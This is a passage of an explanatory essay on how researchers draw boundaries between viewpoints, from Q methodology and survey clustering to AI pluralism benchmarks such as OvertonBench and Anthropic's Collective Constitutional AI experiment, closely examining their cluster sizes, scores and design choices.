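In Q methodology, people rank statements and an analyst looks for people with similar rankings. The psychologist William Stephenson introduced it in 1935. Researchers at the time used factor analysis to find tests on which people's scores rose and fell together, and Stephenson turned the technique round to compare people. Brown (1993), in *A Primer on Q Methodology*, describes the steps:

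1. Collect what people say about a topic, for example from interviews or newspapers.
2. Select a set of statements, often a few dozen, that covers the range of opinion.
3. Ask each participant to place the statements on a grid from "most disagree" to "most agree", with a fixed number of places in each column.
4. Calculate the correlation between every two people's rankings.
5. Use factor analysis to find a few typical rankings, called factors, and each person's loading, which is how strongly their ranking correlates with each factor.
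6. Rotate the factors to make the pattern clearer.
7. Interpret each factor from the statements it ranks highest and lowest, if possible with the help of interviews.

Brown's example is an online debate about Q methodology itself. Brown ranked 20 statements from −3 to +3, then constructed rankings for nine other positions, including that of a participant called "Follet". Everyone fills the same grid, so the squares of each person's scores always add up to 66. The squared differences between Brown's scores and Follet's add up to 220, which gives a correlation of

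1 − 220 ÷ (66 + 66) = −0.67

so each tends to reject what the other accepts.

Rotation gives the analyst a lot of freedom. Turning the axes changes the loadings, which are coordinates, without changing how similar any two people are. At first, the ranking for Kerlinger, a textbook author, had loadings of 0.50 on factor A and 0.47 on factor B. Brown remembered that another participant, "Martin", had cited Kerlinger with approval, and turned the axes by about 70 degrees so that one axis ran between Kerlinger and Martin. Kerlinger's loadings became 0.62 and −0.31, and after further rotation he and Martin were the only two people on one factor. A standard automatic rotation would have given almost the same result here. But Brown notes that there are infinitely many possible rotations, that analysts may draw on "preconceived ideas, vague notions, and prior knowledge", and that the results often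 differ from those of standard rotations.

In a Q study, participants control their own rankings, while the analyst chooses the statements, the number of factors and the angle of the axes. Kampen and Tamás (2014), in *Overly ambitious*, reviewed how researchers use the method and concluded that it doesn't deliver the promised insight into subjectivity or deal adequately with threats to validity. Q studies rarely include more than 50 people, according to Brown, so they can help researchers decide which viewpoints to list when measuring coverage, but not estimate how many people hold each one.

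People may not recognise the viewpoint that comes out of their own rankings. Brown (1994), in *Q Methodology as the Foundation for a Science of Subjectivity*, reports a study of opinions on animal experiments. One factor, which Brown named the Absolutists, consisted of committed animal rights activists. Its score for "I could not kill or hurt any living creature needlessly" was 0, compared with +3 and +4 for the other two factors. The activists were chagrined to see this. They had used the top places on the grid for criticisms of scientists and their experiments, so the 0 shows that those criticisms mattered more to them, not that they were indifferent to cruelty. Letting them correct the result might have made it describe them better, or might have hidden something true about their priorities.

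### Representing discourses instead of people

In *Discursive Representation*, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008) propose using methods like this to choose who takes part in political deliberation. They want to represent discourses, meaning shared ways of understanding an issue, including who can act on it and why. For example, one discourse on criminal justice is that crime is a rational choice and should be deterred, while another is that crime has social causes and should be addressed through social policy. A "Chamber of Discourses" would have articulate representatives of each discourse.

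This differs from dividing the public into groups, because one person can hold several discourses. Dryzek and Niemeyer give the example of a government employee who prefers one party on moral grounds but votes for another to protect their job. Putting this person in a single group leaves out part of what they think.

Every relevant discourse also gets a place, however few people hold it. Dryzek and Niemeyer argue that decisions improve when people can criticise proposals from every angle, and that allocating seats in proportion to numbers may push a group towards an extreme if most members already lean that way. Even a position nobody holds, such as a devil's advocate's, can be useful. This is an argument for unweighted coverage when an AI answer is meant to help someone think through a decision.

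One way to choose representatives is to pick people with high loadings on a discourse, meaning that their views match it closely. A study of Russia in the late 1990s identified three discourses, one of which remained committed to democracy despite the country's political disasters. The person with the highest loading on it (0.70) was a public relations manager. On another, which favoured economic development under a disciplined autocracy, a student and a construction worker tied for the highest loading (0.60). Sampling by occupation would give no reason to group those two together.

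However, nobody authorised these representatives to speak for anyone. Dryzek and Niemeyer acknowledge that the method seems to replace a political process with social science and could empower an "unaccountable social scientific elite". They suggest letting citizens choose the statements, asking prospective representatives whether a plain-language summary of the discourse describes them, and letting people with high loadings on a discourse pick their own representative. These steps would give participants much more control, but the analysis would still determine the number of discourses.

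### The group people choose and the group they are given

Self-identification lets each person choose their own group. In *Detect opinion-based groups and reveal polarisation in survey data*, Dinkelberg, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2021) give figures that can be used to compare chosen groups with computed ones. They used American election surveys from 2012 and 2016, with ten policy questions selected because the answers help to tell Democrats from Republicans. They linked respondents who gave similar answers, and an algorithm divided the resulting network into two large clusters.

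| Year and cluster | Democrats | Republicans | Other or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, mostly Democratic | 1,004 | 547 | 942 |
| 2012, mostly Republican | 71 | 308 | 167 |
| 2016, mostly Democratic | 612 | 119 | 372 |
| 2016, mostly Republican | 151 | 596 | 424 |

In 2016, 18% of respondents who named one of the two parties were in the cluster dominated by the other. In 2012 the share was 32%, and the mostly Democratic cluster contained 64% of all Republicans. This is a large mismatch for questions chosen to separate the parties. More than a third of respondents in each year named neither party, and the algorithm put them in one of the two clusters anyway.

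Dinkelberg and colleagues conclude that Americans became more polarised between the two surveys. They may be right, but the 2012 clusters were very unequal in size, and the algorithm had to split the network several times to get a large enough second cluster. Some of the Republicans in the "wrong" cluster may be there because of where the algorithm made those splits.

The better grouping depends on what the evaluator claims. A Republican who answers ten questions like a typical Democrat may still vote Republican for reasons the questions don't cover, such as religion or family loyalty. An evaluator who claims that a chatbot represents Republicans should therefore ask people who call themselves Republicans. The clusters are better evidence for a claim about people with certain policy views.

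Research on opinion-based groups suggests that a set of shared opinions can become a sign of who belongs. Dinkelberg and colleagues cite a study from the Covid pandemic in which groups formed around trust or distrust in science, and the distrustful group was less likely to follow advice on hand-washing and distancing. A computed group can therefore matter to how people behave before anyone has named it. But similar answers don't prove that people feel they belong together, and the clusters themselves may be unreliable. When Dinkelberg and colleagues applied two algorithms to a survey on science and health, the results matched for 98.5% of respondents in Singapore but only 54% in Cameroon, where two unrelated divisions with the same group sizes would match for about 59%.

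### Communities that write their own categories

Three disability organisations had much more control in a project on AI-generated images, described in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026). The organisations were for people with vision impairments in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya and little people in the United States. Each put together 400 photographs showing how they want others to see them, and sorted these into three to five themes that it defined and named itself, such as education or employment. The Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments considered it important to show blind students in school and at work, because many people there assume that educating them is pointless.

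A designated leader from each community then rated AI-generated images from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a model to predict those ratings. They used one overall rating because, by a standard they cite, scoring several qualities isn't participatory if researchers define those qualities. The model's scores matched the leaders' ratings significantly better than standard automated measures did.

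But each set of ratings came from one person. The researchers argue that the leaders earned the authority to speak for their communities by building consensus before they rated anything. For one community, they also checked whether the leader rated repeated images consistently, but this check can't show whether other members would have given the same ratings.

### Deciding what counts as a side

In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) describe a series of online dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, which they ran from April to July 2024 with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations. Palestinian citizens of Israel may not fully identify with either side, so the organisers made them a third group, alongside Israeli Jews and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. This choice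 affected how the dialogues were run, because each group held its own before about 120 people took part in a joint one.

The third group made agreement harder to reach, because the main measure was a statement's lowest agreement rate in any group. Suppose there are 50 Israeli Jews, 50 Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and 20 Palestinian citizens of Israel (the real numbers aren't public). A statement has 90% support in both larger groups and 50% in the smallest, so it scores 50%. If the organisers merged the 20 people into either larger group, the statement would score 79%, and their objections would be much less visible.

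To find promising statements, Konya and colleagues used both stipulated and learned groups. They first looked for statements with high agreement in every demographic group. But participants voted on only some of the statements, and software predicted their other votes. With many categories, such as age, gender and religiosity, one wrong prediction for one small group could eliminate a statement that bridged the main divide. So they also used the Community Notes model and kept any statement that passed either test. A language model condensed these into a short list.

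In the final vote, participants voted on every statement on the list, and the organisers counted only real votes, using the three stipulated groups. It seems sensible to use a learned axis to rescue good candidates but stipulated groups for the final count, because "agreement on every side" is convincing only if readers know what the sides are. All ten published statements had at least 84% support in each group. Support was lowest for a call to end the occupation and settlement expansion, and highest, at 96%, for both peoples' right to self-determination. To avoid misuse, Konya and colleagues didn't publish separate results for each side, so outsiders can't check what a different grouping would have shown. They also stress that peacebuilders don't represent the wider populations.

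The organisers chose the three sides, so the grouping is researcher-defined. But representatives of the sides reviewed the questions, the draft statements and the results, and discussion changed what some categories meant. After the first dialogue, the Israeli participants' "red lines" included justifying the attack of 7 October 2023. In a meeting of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders, some worried that this would rule out any discussion of why the attack happened. The group agreed that calling the attack morally right was unacceptable but explaining its causes was acceptable. Clustering votes on the original wording couldn't have produced that distinction.

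### How much control each method gives

| Method | Write the items | Judge which are alike | Choose own group | Name the groups | Set the number | Contest the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party label in a survey | No | No | From a list | No | No | No |
| Polis | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Survey with similarity judgments | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Q methodology | Partly | No | No | No | No | Sometimes |
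| Peacebuilder dialogues | Yes | No | From a list | No | No | Partly |
| Disability photo collections | Yes | Yes | Not applicable | Yes | Yes | Through a leader |

The photo collections come closest to letting participants draw the boundaries, but they sort pictures into themes rather than people into groups. Participants who control one step don't necessarily control the others. The easiest improvement would probably be to let participants contest the result. A convener could send each opinion group its description and ask whether it fits, without changing the rest of the method.

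### Should participants draw the boundaries?

The argument for participant control rests on three premises:

1. A division of the public is legitimate only if the people in it can recognise and accept it.
2. People's own categories distort their views less than categories that outsiders impose.
3. Groups that people define themselves are still usable for measuring how well an AI system represents them.

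The demand for acceptance is in line with Revel and Pénigaud's "mirror" criterion, but organised factions are best placed to say what they accept. Suppose the 20 residents who want to protect local shops (C1) register as four associations of five people each, which makes seven groups instead of four. Answer B, about shops and the lack of consultation, now covers five of the seven, and answer A, which supports car-free streets with exemptions, covers two. Before, each covered two of four. Counting people instead of groups would remove the advantage of splitting, but also the protection that equal weights give to small groups. Scoring by the lowest agreement rate strengthens the incentive to register separately, because any recognised group can then give a statement a low score by rejecting it. Someone therefore has to decide which groups qualify, and *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition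 in Generative AI* (2026) points out that it is unclear who should have that authority. Revel and Pénigaud also argue that a collective will doesn't exist independently of the procedure used to find it, so a map drawn by participants would be one reasonable picture among several.

The premise about imposed categories is stronger. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) argues that equating a perspective with a demographic label wrongly treats every member of a group as an expert on its oppression. But people can only claim a category they can name. The ten wheelchair users who might reject a popular answer about car-free streets include both supporters and opponents, and they may never have met. Dryzek and Niemeyer also allow for discourses that many people share in part and nobody holds in full. No one would sign up as a member of such a group, but a computation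 might find it, just as Kawamoto and Aoki's algorithm found people who wanted neither candidate. The approach in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) requires no names, because the groups that deserve representation depend entirely on which comments users approve of.

A community's own categories can also be imposed on some of its members. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* notes that social groups are internally diverse and their boundaries politically contested. When developers optimise an AI system for one version of a group, members who disagree with that version may find it harder to be heard.

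The main problem with using self-made groups for measurement is that the scores are hard to compare. If residents divide themselves into four groups on car-free streets and five on parking charges, a chatbot that covers three groups each time scores 3/4 and 3/5, but it hasn't necessarily done worse on parking. Likewise, a rating of 4 from the leader of one disability organisation may not mean the same as a 4 from the leader of another. Residents' own groups are therefore most useful for finding what an answer to a particular question omits, while comparisons between questions still need preset groups.

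## Benchmarks that count the viewpoints an AI answer covers

Benchmark designers put the same questions to many AI models and score all the answers the same way, so they have to settle on a list of viewpoints for each question. Most write the list themselves or extract it from existing text. For OvertonBench, Poole-Dayan and colleagues instead asked people for their views and had them vote on each other's.

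### How OvertonBench works

The benchmark has 60 questions. Fifteen are political questions from Model Slant, on topics such as gun control and tariffs. The other 45 come from PRISM, a collection of prompts written by people around the world, and include "Is piracy theft?" and "Should family always stick together?". The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States who were representative by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person got three random questions, which works out at about 60 people per question. For each question, participants did the following:

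1. They wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters.
2. They read answers from eight AI models and rated from 1 to 5 how well each one represented their perspective.
3. They voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other participants.

An adapted version of the Polis algorithm then clusters participants by their votes. A cluster counts as covered if the mean rating is 4 or more, and a model's score is its average coverage across all questions.

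The first participants had no one else's statements to vote on, so the researchers supplied some. For the political questions, they used ten statements from a pilot study. For the other 45 questions, a language model wrote eight statements, imitating the style and values of people in the pilot.

### Scores for eight models

The eight models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The table shows their scores, adjusted slightly for question difficulty.

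| Model | All questions | All questions, weighted | Political questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
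| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

In the first column, only Gemma differs significantly from the average, so the order of the other seven means little. Poole-Dayan and colleagues emphasize more how far all the scores are from 1. Even if a cluster counts as covered when just one of the eight answers covers it, the score is only 0.69.

Seven of the eight models had weighted scores below 0.524, which is what an answer would score if it covered only the largest cluster on each question. The researchers say this is because people who share a view often disagree about whether an answer represents it. Suppose 40 people share a view, and half of them rate an answer 5 while the other half rate it 2. Their mean rating is 3.5, so the answer doesn't cover them. If the software had put each person in a separate cluster, the answer would cover 20 of the 40 clusters and score 0.5.

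### A different winner for different questions

On the political questions, o4-mini ranked first and DeepSeek V3 last. DeepSeek V3 ranked first on the other questions, where o4-mini was second to last, or last with headcount weights. Poole-Dayan and colleagues conclude that no model is the most pluralistic on every kind of question.

DeepSeek V3 leads overall largely because three-quarters of the questions aren't political. If the two question sets counted equally, o4-mini would lead with 0.377 and DeepSeek V3 would be fourth with 0.356. The researchers also left out half of Model Slant's 30 questions because people in the pilot nearly all agreed on them, mostly chose a neutral position, or thought them unimportant. Leaving those out makes sense for a test of disagreement, but the ranking depends on how questions are selected and weighted as well as on the clusters.

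All the models scored higher on the non-political questions. The researchers attribute this to the number of clusters, which averaged 7.1 on those questions and 9.6 on the political ones. The number of clusters may explain part of the difference, but its correlation with coverage was only −0.17.

### Clusters of one person

For each political question, the paper lists the number of clusters and each answer's coverage and weighted coverage. It doesn't list the cluster sizes, but readers can calculate many of them from these figures. On diversity programmes, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer covered one of the four clusters and had a weighted coverage of 0.017. With about 60 participants, that cluster contained about one person (0.017 × 60 ≈ 1), so the answer got a coverage score of 0.25 because one person felt represented by it.

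The same calculation works for other questions. Every weighted score has to correspond to a whole number of people, which gives 60 participants for mass deportations and 61 for each of the other questions in this table.

| Question | Model | Clusters covered | People in those clusters | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass deportations | GPT-4.1 | 4 of 11 | 46 | 0.364 |
| Mass deportations | Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 11 | 4 | 0.364 |
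| Climate policy | o4-mini | 1 of 4 | 49 | 0.250 |
| Climate policy | DeepSeek R1 | 1 of 4 | 3 | 0.250 |
| Death penalty | GPT-4.1 | 3 of 9 | 25 | 0.333 |
| Death penalty | DeepSeek R1 | 4 of 9 | 4 | 0.444 |
| Gay conversion therapy | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 of 13 | 50 | 0.154 |
| Gay conversion therapy | o4-mini | 5 of 13 | 53 | 0.385 |

On the death penalty, DeepSeek R1 scored higher than GPT-4.1 by covering four clusters of one person each, while GPT-4.1 covered clusters with 25 people in total.

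Conversion therapy is the most extreme case. Three models covered the two clusters that contained 50 of the 61 participants, which gives a weighted coverage of 0.820 but an unweighted coverage of only 2/13 = 0.154, because each of the other 11 participants formed a cluster of one. If the researchers had left out clusters of one, all eight models would have scored 1.0 on this question. On mass deportations, the same change would have cut Llama 4 Maverick's score from 0.364 to 0.

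Single-person clusters are common on the political questions. The question about firing government workers has 19 clusters for 59 people, and at least 13 of those clusters contain only one person. Across all 15 political questions, at least 43 of the 144 clusters contain only one person, and at least 11 questions have such a cluster. These are minimums because not every cluster's size can be worked out from the scores. The paper describes tiny clusters as rare, which may be true of the other 45 questions, but it gives no such breakdown for them.

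Counting these people is defensible because a view held by one participant in 60 could be held by millions of Americans, and Overton pluralism is supposed to protect views that few people hold. But under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, a view needs either some evidence or a significant share of the population behind it, and OvertonBench doesn't check for either. One rating is also weak evidence that an answer represents a viewpoint. If the person covered by Claude's answer on diversity programmes had given it a 3, Claude would have scored 0 on that question.

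Weighted coverage largely avoids the problem, because a cluster with one person in it counts for only about 1/60 of the total. On the political questions, o4-mini also has the highest weighted score, 0.540 compared with 0.397 for the runner-up, so its lead doesn't depend on single-person clusters.

### Who drew the boundaries

In an appendix about how the project developed, Poole-Dayan writes that the aim was to let participants define the clusters themselves. Poole-Dayan and colleagues deny that an external algorithm imposed them. The clusters had to be fine enough to capture real minority views, but not so fine that they split up the majority.

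Participants did provide the votes, and this is a real advantage over having a language model sort their statements, since a model might bring in its own biases. But votes alone don't determine how many clusters there are or who belongs to each. The researchers gave the software four settings to try:

- **Maximum number of clusters:** 10 or 20.
- **Distance threshold:** 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.
- **Outlier threshold:** 0.2, 0.6 or 1.0.
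- **Minimum cluster size:** 1, 3 or 5 people.

The software creates a new cluster when someone is too far from all the existing ones, and it merges clusters that are very similar. For every question, the researchers ran 54 combinations of settings from five random starting points each, which made 270 ways of dividing the participants. They kept the division with the highest silhouette score. These scores averaged 0.38, which they describe as moderate separation with some overlap.

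A different cap on the number of clusters would have produced different viewpoints from the same votes. Polis, for example, never reports more than five groups, but 12 of OvertonBench's 15 political questions have more than five clusters.

The silhouette score may also explain why so many people ended up in clusters of their own. A person's score depends on how close they are to the other members of their cluster, and someone with no other members gets 0 by convention. Someone who fits badly into every cluster would otherwise get a negative score, so putting them alone raises the average and makes the cluster they leave tighter. The researchers allowed this by including one as a possible minimum cluster size, whereas a minimum of three would have ruled it out.

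Some of these people may be in a cluster of their own only because they voted on different statements from everyone else. If two participants each vote on ten statements drawn at random from 60, they have fewer than two in common on average, and about one pair in seven has none. The software ignores missing votes instead of filling them in as Polis does, so it may calculate how similar two people are from only one or two votes. Some participants voted on more than ten statements, which would increase the overlap. The dataset is public, so a researcher could read what a person in a cluster of one wrote to find out whether they hold a distinct view.

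### What the checks cover

The paper's robustness check varies only the rating a cluster needs to count as covered, from 3.6 to 4.0. The researchers report that the top three models stayed the same over the full set of questions. The median rank correlation with the original order (Kendall's τ, where 1 means an identical order) was 0.64 for unweighted scores. With eight models, this corresponds to about five of the 28 pairs changing places. The orders within each set of questions were more stable, at 0.84 for the political questions and 0.93 for the others.

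This check can't detect problems with clusters of one or two people. Ratings are whole numbers, so one person's rating can't fall between 3 and 4, and the mean of two ratings can't fall between 3.5 and 4. Moving the threshold within the range 3.6 to 4.0 therefore never changes whether such a cluster meets it.

The researchers tried many settings to find the best clusters, but they report model scores for only one of the resulting sets. They could have scored the models again with a minimum cluster size of three, or with the second-best clustering, without collecting new data.

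An earlier version of the project allows a partial comparison between two ways of defining viewpoints. Poole-Dayan and colleagues first scored the same eight models with 100 participants and 30 questions. They had no votes yet, and each participant chose one of three preset positions (liberal, conservative or neutral). o4-mini scored highest then too. Its lead on political questions is more credible because it appeared both when researchers defined the viewpoints and when an algorithm did. Gemma was less consistent, scoring below average in the early version but close to average on the later political questions.

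To show that the clusters are meaningful, Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared how people voted on statements from inside and outside their own cluster. People approved of 85% of the statements by fellow members and disapproved of 6%. For statements by others, they approved of 49% and disapproved of 38%. Some of this difference is expected, because the software used the same votes to form the clusters. Someone who rejected a cluster's statements would probably have been placed in another one, where their disapproval counts as disagreement between clusters. But the algorithm doesn't appear to use information about who wrote each statement, so the result isn't wholly circular. A stronger test would form the clusters from some of the votes and check whether they predict the rest, as Andreou and Sirivianos did with ratings of Community Notes.

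High agreement within clusters also can't show that the number of clusters is right. If 49 people all approve of each other's statements, splitting them into two clusters still leaves high agreement within each.

### Neutral answers can leave people out

Seven of the models also appear in Model Slant, which measures how partisan people find a model's answers. On the 15 political questions, models with more neutral answers tended to have lower coverage, with a correlation of −0.41. o4-mini had the highest coverage of all, and Model Slant ranks it second most slanted.

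Poole-Dayan and colleagues see a potential trade-off, because a model that describes several views may look biased next to one that gives a generic centrist answer. With only seven models, however, a correlation this strong would occur more than a third of the time if slant and coverage were unrelated. One unusual model, such as o4-mini, can also change the correlation substantially. The results are consistent with either a trade-off or no relationship. They are still evidence against using neutrality as a substitute for coverage, because that would require a strong positive relationship between the two.

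### Scores for newer models

Recruiting 1,208 people for every new model would be slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also built an automated version for the political questions. They give Gemini 2.5 Pro what a participant wrote and that person's ratings of seven answers, and ask it to predict the rating of the eighth. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Using the average of the person's other seven ratings as the prediction was nearly as accurate, with an average error of 0.70 points.

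The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between the automated and human scores. The researchers calculated this by replacing one model's human ratings at a time with predictions and keeping the human ratings for the other seven models, so most of each ranking was bound to match. Comparing the eight predicted scores directly with the eight human scores gives a rank correlation of only 0.26. This is mainly because of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which Gemini predicted a score of 0.329 while people's ratings gave 0.226. Without Claude, the correlation is 0.68.

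The researchers then used this method on three newer models. Grok 4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, the lowest of all 11 models. An error as large as the one for Claude could move any of them several places in the ranking. These scores also reuse the original clusters. Errors in individual predictions tend to cancel out in a cluster of 49 people, but in a cluster of one, a single error can change whether that cluster counts as covered.

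*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) reports a score of 0.441 for GPT-5.4 across both sets of questions. That score isn't comparable with DeepSeek V3's 0.417 because the researchers adjusted the benchmark, used a smaller model to predict the ratings, and told GPT-5.4 to give several perspectives.

Their main aim was to train small models to cover more viewpoints without being told to. They started from a dataset of situations with perspectives that a language model had written and people had reviewed. After removing near-duplicates, they had a language model add perspectives until every situation had at least five. They then rewarded the model being trained according to the share of listed perspectives that its answer matched. With this reward alone, the answers kept getting longer. A second reward, for perspectives distinct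 from each other, stopped this.

A model with 8 billion parameters scored 47.2 on a test made from the dataset it was trained on, while GPT-5.4 scored 39.2. On the adjusted OvertonBench, GPT-5.4 scored higher, at 0.441 to the smaller model's 0.428. The smaller model's advantage on the first test may come partly from having learned what the dataset's authors count as a perspective, including that there are always at least five.

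### Lists of viewpoints taken from text

Other benchmarks extract viewpoints from what people have already written, which is much cheaper than running a new survey. These benchmarks divide opinions instead of people. If someone posts that car-free streets would be cleaner but bad for shops, software can count two viewpoints, whereas OvertonBench would place that person in one cluster. Researchers who use existing text also can't normally ask the writers whether they feel represented, so they check whether an answer contains each opinion. If an answer mentions the worry about shops only to dismiss it, software might count that as coverage, but people who share the worry would probably rate the answer low.

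Poole-Dayan's appendix describes an early attempt to measure coverage this way, using software that judges whether one text implies another. The software failed on long texts and on sentences that made several claims, which is one reason the team turned to human ratings.

*PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) takes its viewpoints from Kialo, a website where users sort arguments for and against a claim. Each argument counts as one opinion, and the dataset has 762 opinions on 100 topics, with 4 to 18 per topic. GPT-4o rewrote each opinion in five ways, using Reddit comments as a guide to style.

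The researchers then combined several of these passages into a paragraph and asked 12 models, all from 2025 or earlier, how many different opinions it contained. The best model got the number right 36.2% of the time. On the paragraphs that every model got wrong, 71.5% of the answers were too high. One paragraph had eight passages but only four opinions, because half of the passages were versions of the argument that schools enforce conformity and harm students' mental health.

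People matched Kialo's number only 44.0% of the time, and were off by about one on average. When they could see the list of opinions and had to say which one a passage came from, they were right 90.6% of the time. People seem able to recognise Kialo's boundaries once they see them, but often wouldn't draw the same ones themselves. Nie and colleagues argue that using Kialo makes the task less subjective because its moderators, not the researchers, decide where one opinion ends and another begins. That keeps the researchers from adjusting the boundaries to suit their results. But Kialo has separate entries for "Trophy hunting helps conservation efforts" and "Trophy hunting benefits local communities", and a reader could reasonably treat an argument that hunting fees pay for both as one opinion. A model that "overcounts" may just be using finer boundaries than Kialo.

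*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana et al., 2026) counts each cluster of similar claims in a discussion as one viewpoint. The paper uses about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal conflicts. Its method, PluralEval, splits each comment into single-point claims, clusters similar claims and summarises each cluster. The model being tested then has to list a number of plausible opinions in one answer, and another model checks which summaries the answer matches.

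They found that models cover fewer of the crowd's viewpoints when the user reveals a belief, mostly because they leave out opposing ones. In another test, GPT-4.1 had to identify which of two opinions on a personal conflict was more popular on Reddit. It was right 77.4% of the time with a neutral prompt and 71.2% when the prompt included the user's belief. A coverage score from neutral questions, like OvertonBench's, may therefore overstate coverage for users who state their opinions.

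One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that "morally right" and "socially acceptable" might end up as separate viewpoints even if they mean much the same thing in a thread. Mundada and colleagues replied that human evaluators had preferred their clusters to those of another method 65.5% of the time. This shows that their clusters are better than the alternative but doesn't show that each one is distinct. In another check, the model that matches answers to viewpoints agreed with people in 80 of 100 cases. In most of its errors, it counted a viewpoint as covered when the answer gave a subtly different opinion on the same topic. The researchers argue that this doesn't affect comparisons between models because all of them benefit. That holds only if they benefit equally, and a model that writes vague answers probably benefits more.

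Reddit also limits which viewpoints can appear, since its users are disproportionately men. Wu and Bodhwani accept data from one platform if the researchers name the population it represents. Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe their results as specific to Reddit.

*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* defines a perspective by the mix of topics in a book review. Software first clusters individual sentences from Goodreads reviews by meaning, without a preset number of clusters. One cluster might be about the ending and another about the writing style. The software then counts how many of each review's sentences fall into each cluster, and k-means uses those counts to divide each book's reviews into five "perspectives".

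The level of grouping changes which model looks more pluralistic. These are the results when the models wrote reviews from the point of view of many different personas:

| Model | Sentence clusters covered | Perspectives covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 97.9% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.5% | 50.4% |

Gemini's reviews covered many topics but combined them in similar ways, while GPT-4.1's left out a third of the topics and still matched more of the perspectives. Human reviews that the researchers had set aside covered 97.6% of the perspectives, so the low scores aren't simply due to perspectives that no new review could match. But the researchers fixed the number of perspectives at five for every book, as Flechtner did for every topic, and the paper doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 would still be ahead with three or ten.

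Grouping sentences by meaning can also put opposite opinions together. One cluster contained both "Read this book before you die" and a reader's remark that they weren't sure why it was on so many lists of top books. Both are about the book's reputation, but a model that wrote only the praise would be counted as covering the cluster without expressing the doubt. Clustering people by their votes would be more likely to separate the two opinions.

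Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, studied which solutions to climate change AI models suggest. They collected 105,600 short answers from models and had another model extract the key terms. They used software to cluster a sample of 12,000 terms, then edited the clusters by hand into 48 topics, to avoid relying entirely on either the software or their own preconceptions. They then compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, to see which topics became rarer.

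This list doesn't need human participants because it is meant to measure what that training removes. It can't show whether a model covers the public's views, because the 48 topics leave out any solution that people support but none of the models mentioned.

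## Collective constitutions: what the grouping decided

The groups in a benchmark affect how a finished model scores, but groups can also affect how a model behaves if its developer uses them to choose the rules it learns. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that promotes public input into AI, tried this with about 1,000 Americans.

Their experiment used Constitutional AI, a training method in which a grader model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The list of principles is called a constitution. Anthropic's employees had put together the constitution for its chatbot, Claude. For the experiment, the organisers wrote a second one based on public votes and trained a model on it.

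### From 1,002 people to 75 principles

The table shows who made the main decision at each step of the process described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024).

| Step | Result | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit a sample | 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography | Organisers |
| Write opening statements | 21 statements | Organisers |
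| Submit statements and vote on Polis | 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes | Participants |
| Moderate the statements | 275 left | Organisers |
| Group the participants | Two opinion groups | Algorithm |
| Rank statements by agreement across groups | Scores from 0.04 to 0.96 | Algorithm, using the votes |
| Set a cut-off | 95 distinct ideas | Organisers |
| Merge and reword | 75 principles | Organisers |

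The sample was narrower than the first row suggests. Only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family could take part, because participants in earlier trials without this filter had submitted confused or off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But reading about AI and discussing it is a stricter requirement than having heard of one product. The sample also wasn't balanced by race, which the survey company's tools didn't cover.

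Moderation removed about three-quarters of the statements. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post about the experiment, the Collective Intelligence Project moderated alone, using criteria set in advance. It removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful statements, but also requests that a model couldn't carry out, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". Excluding such requests was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but it removed a potentially divisive question.

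The published lists show that nine of the organisers' 21 opening statements reappear in the constitution, either alone or merged with similar statements from participants. The organisers had based five of those nine on Anthropic's own constitution. This suggests that the opening statements had more influence than the organisers think. They believe the statements made little difference because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. Participants might have proposed the same ideas anyway, since few people would object to, for example, a rule against endorsing torture.

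The team also drew boundaries between opinions by merging similar statements. Three members turned ten statements about objectivity into four, thirteen about reliability and honesty into eight, and three about disability into one. An idea expressed in several principles probably has more influence in training than an idea expressed in one. Anthropic acknowledges that keeping the duplicates might have reflected majority opinion better and isn't sure it made the right choice.

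*C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write constitutions, used participants' original statements rather than the public constitution, because researchers had modified the statements to create it. The study included the 20 statements with the most agreement and the 20 with the most disagreement.

### What the two groups changed

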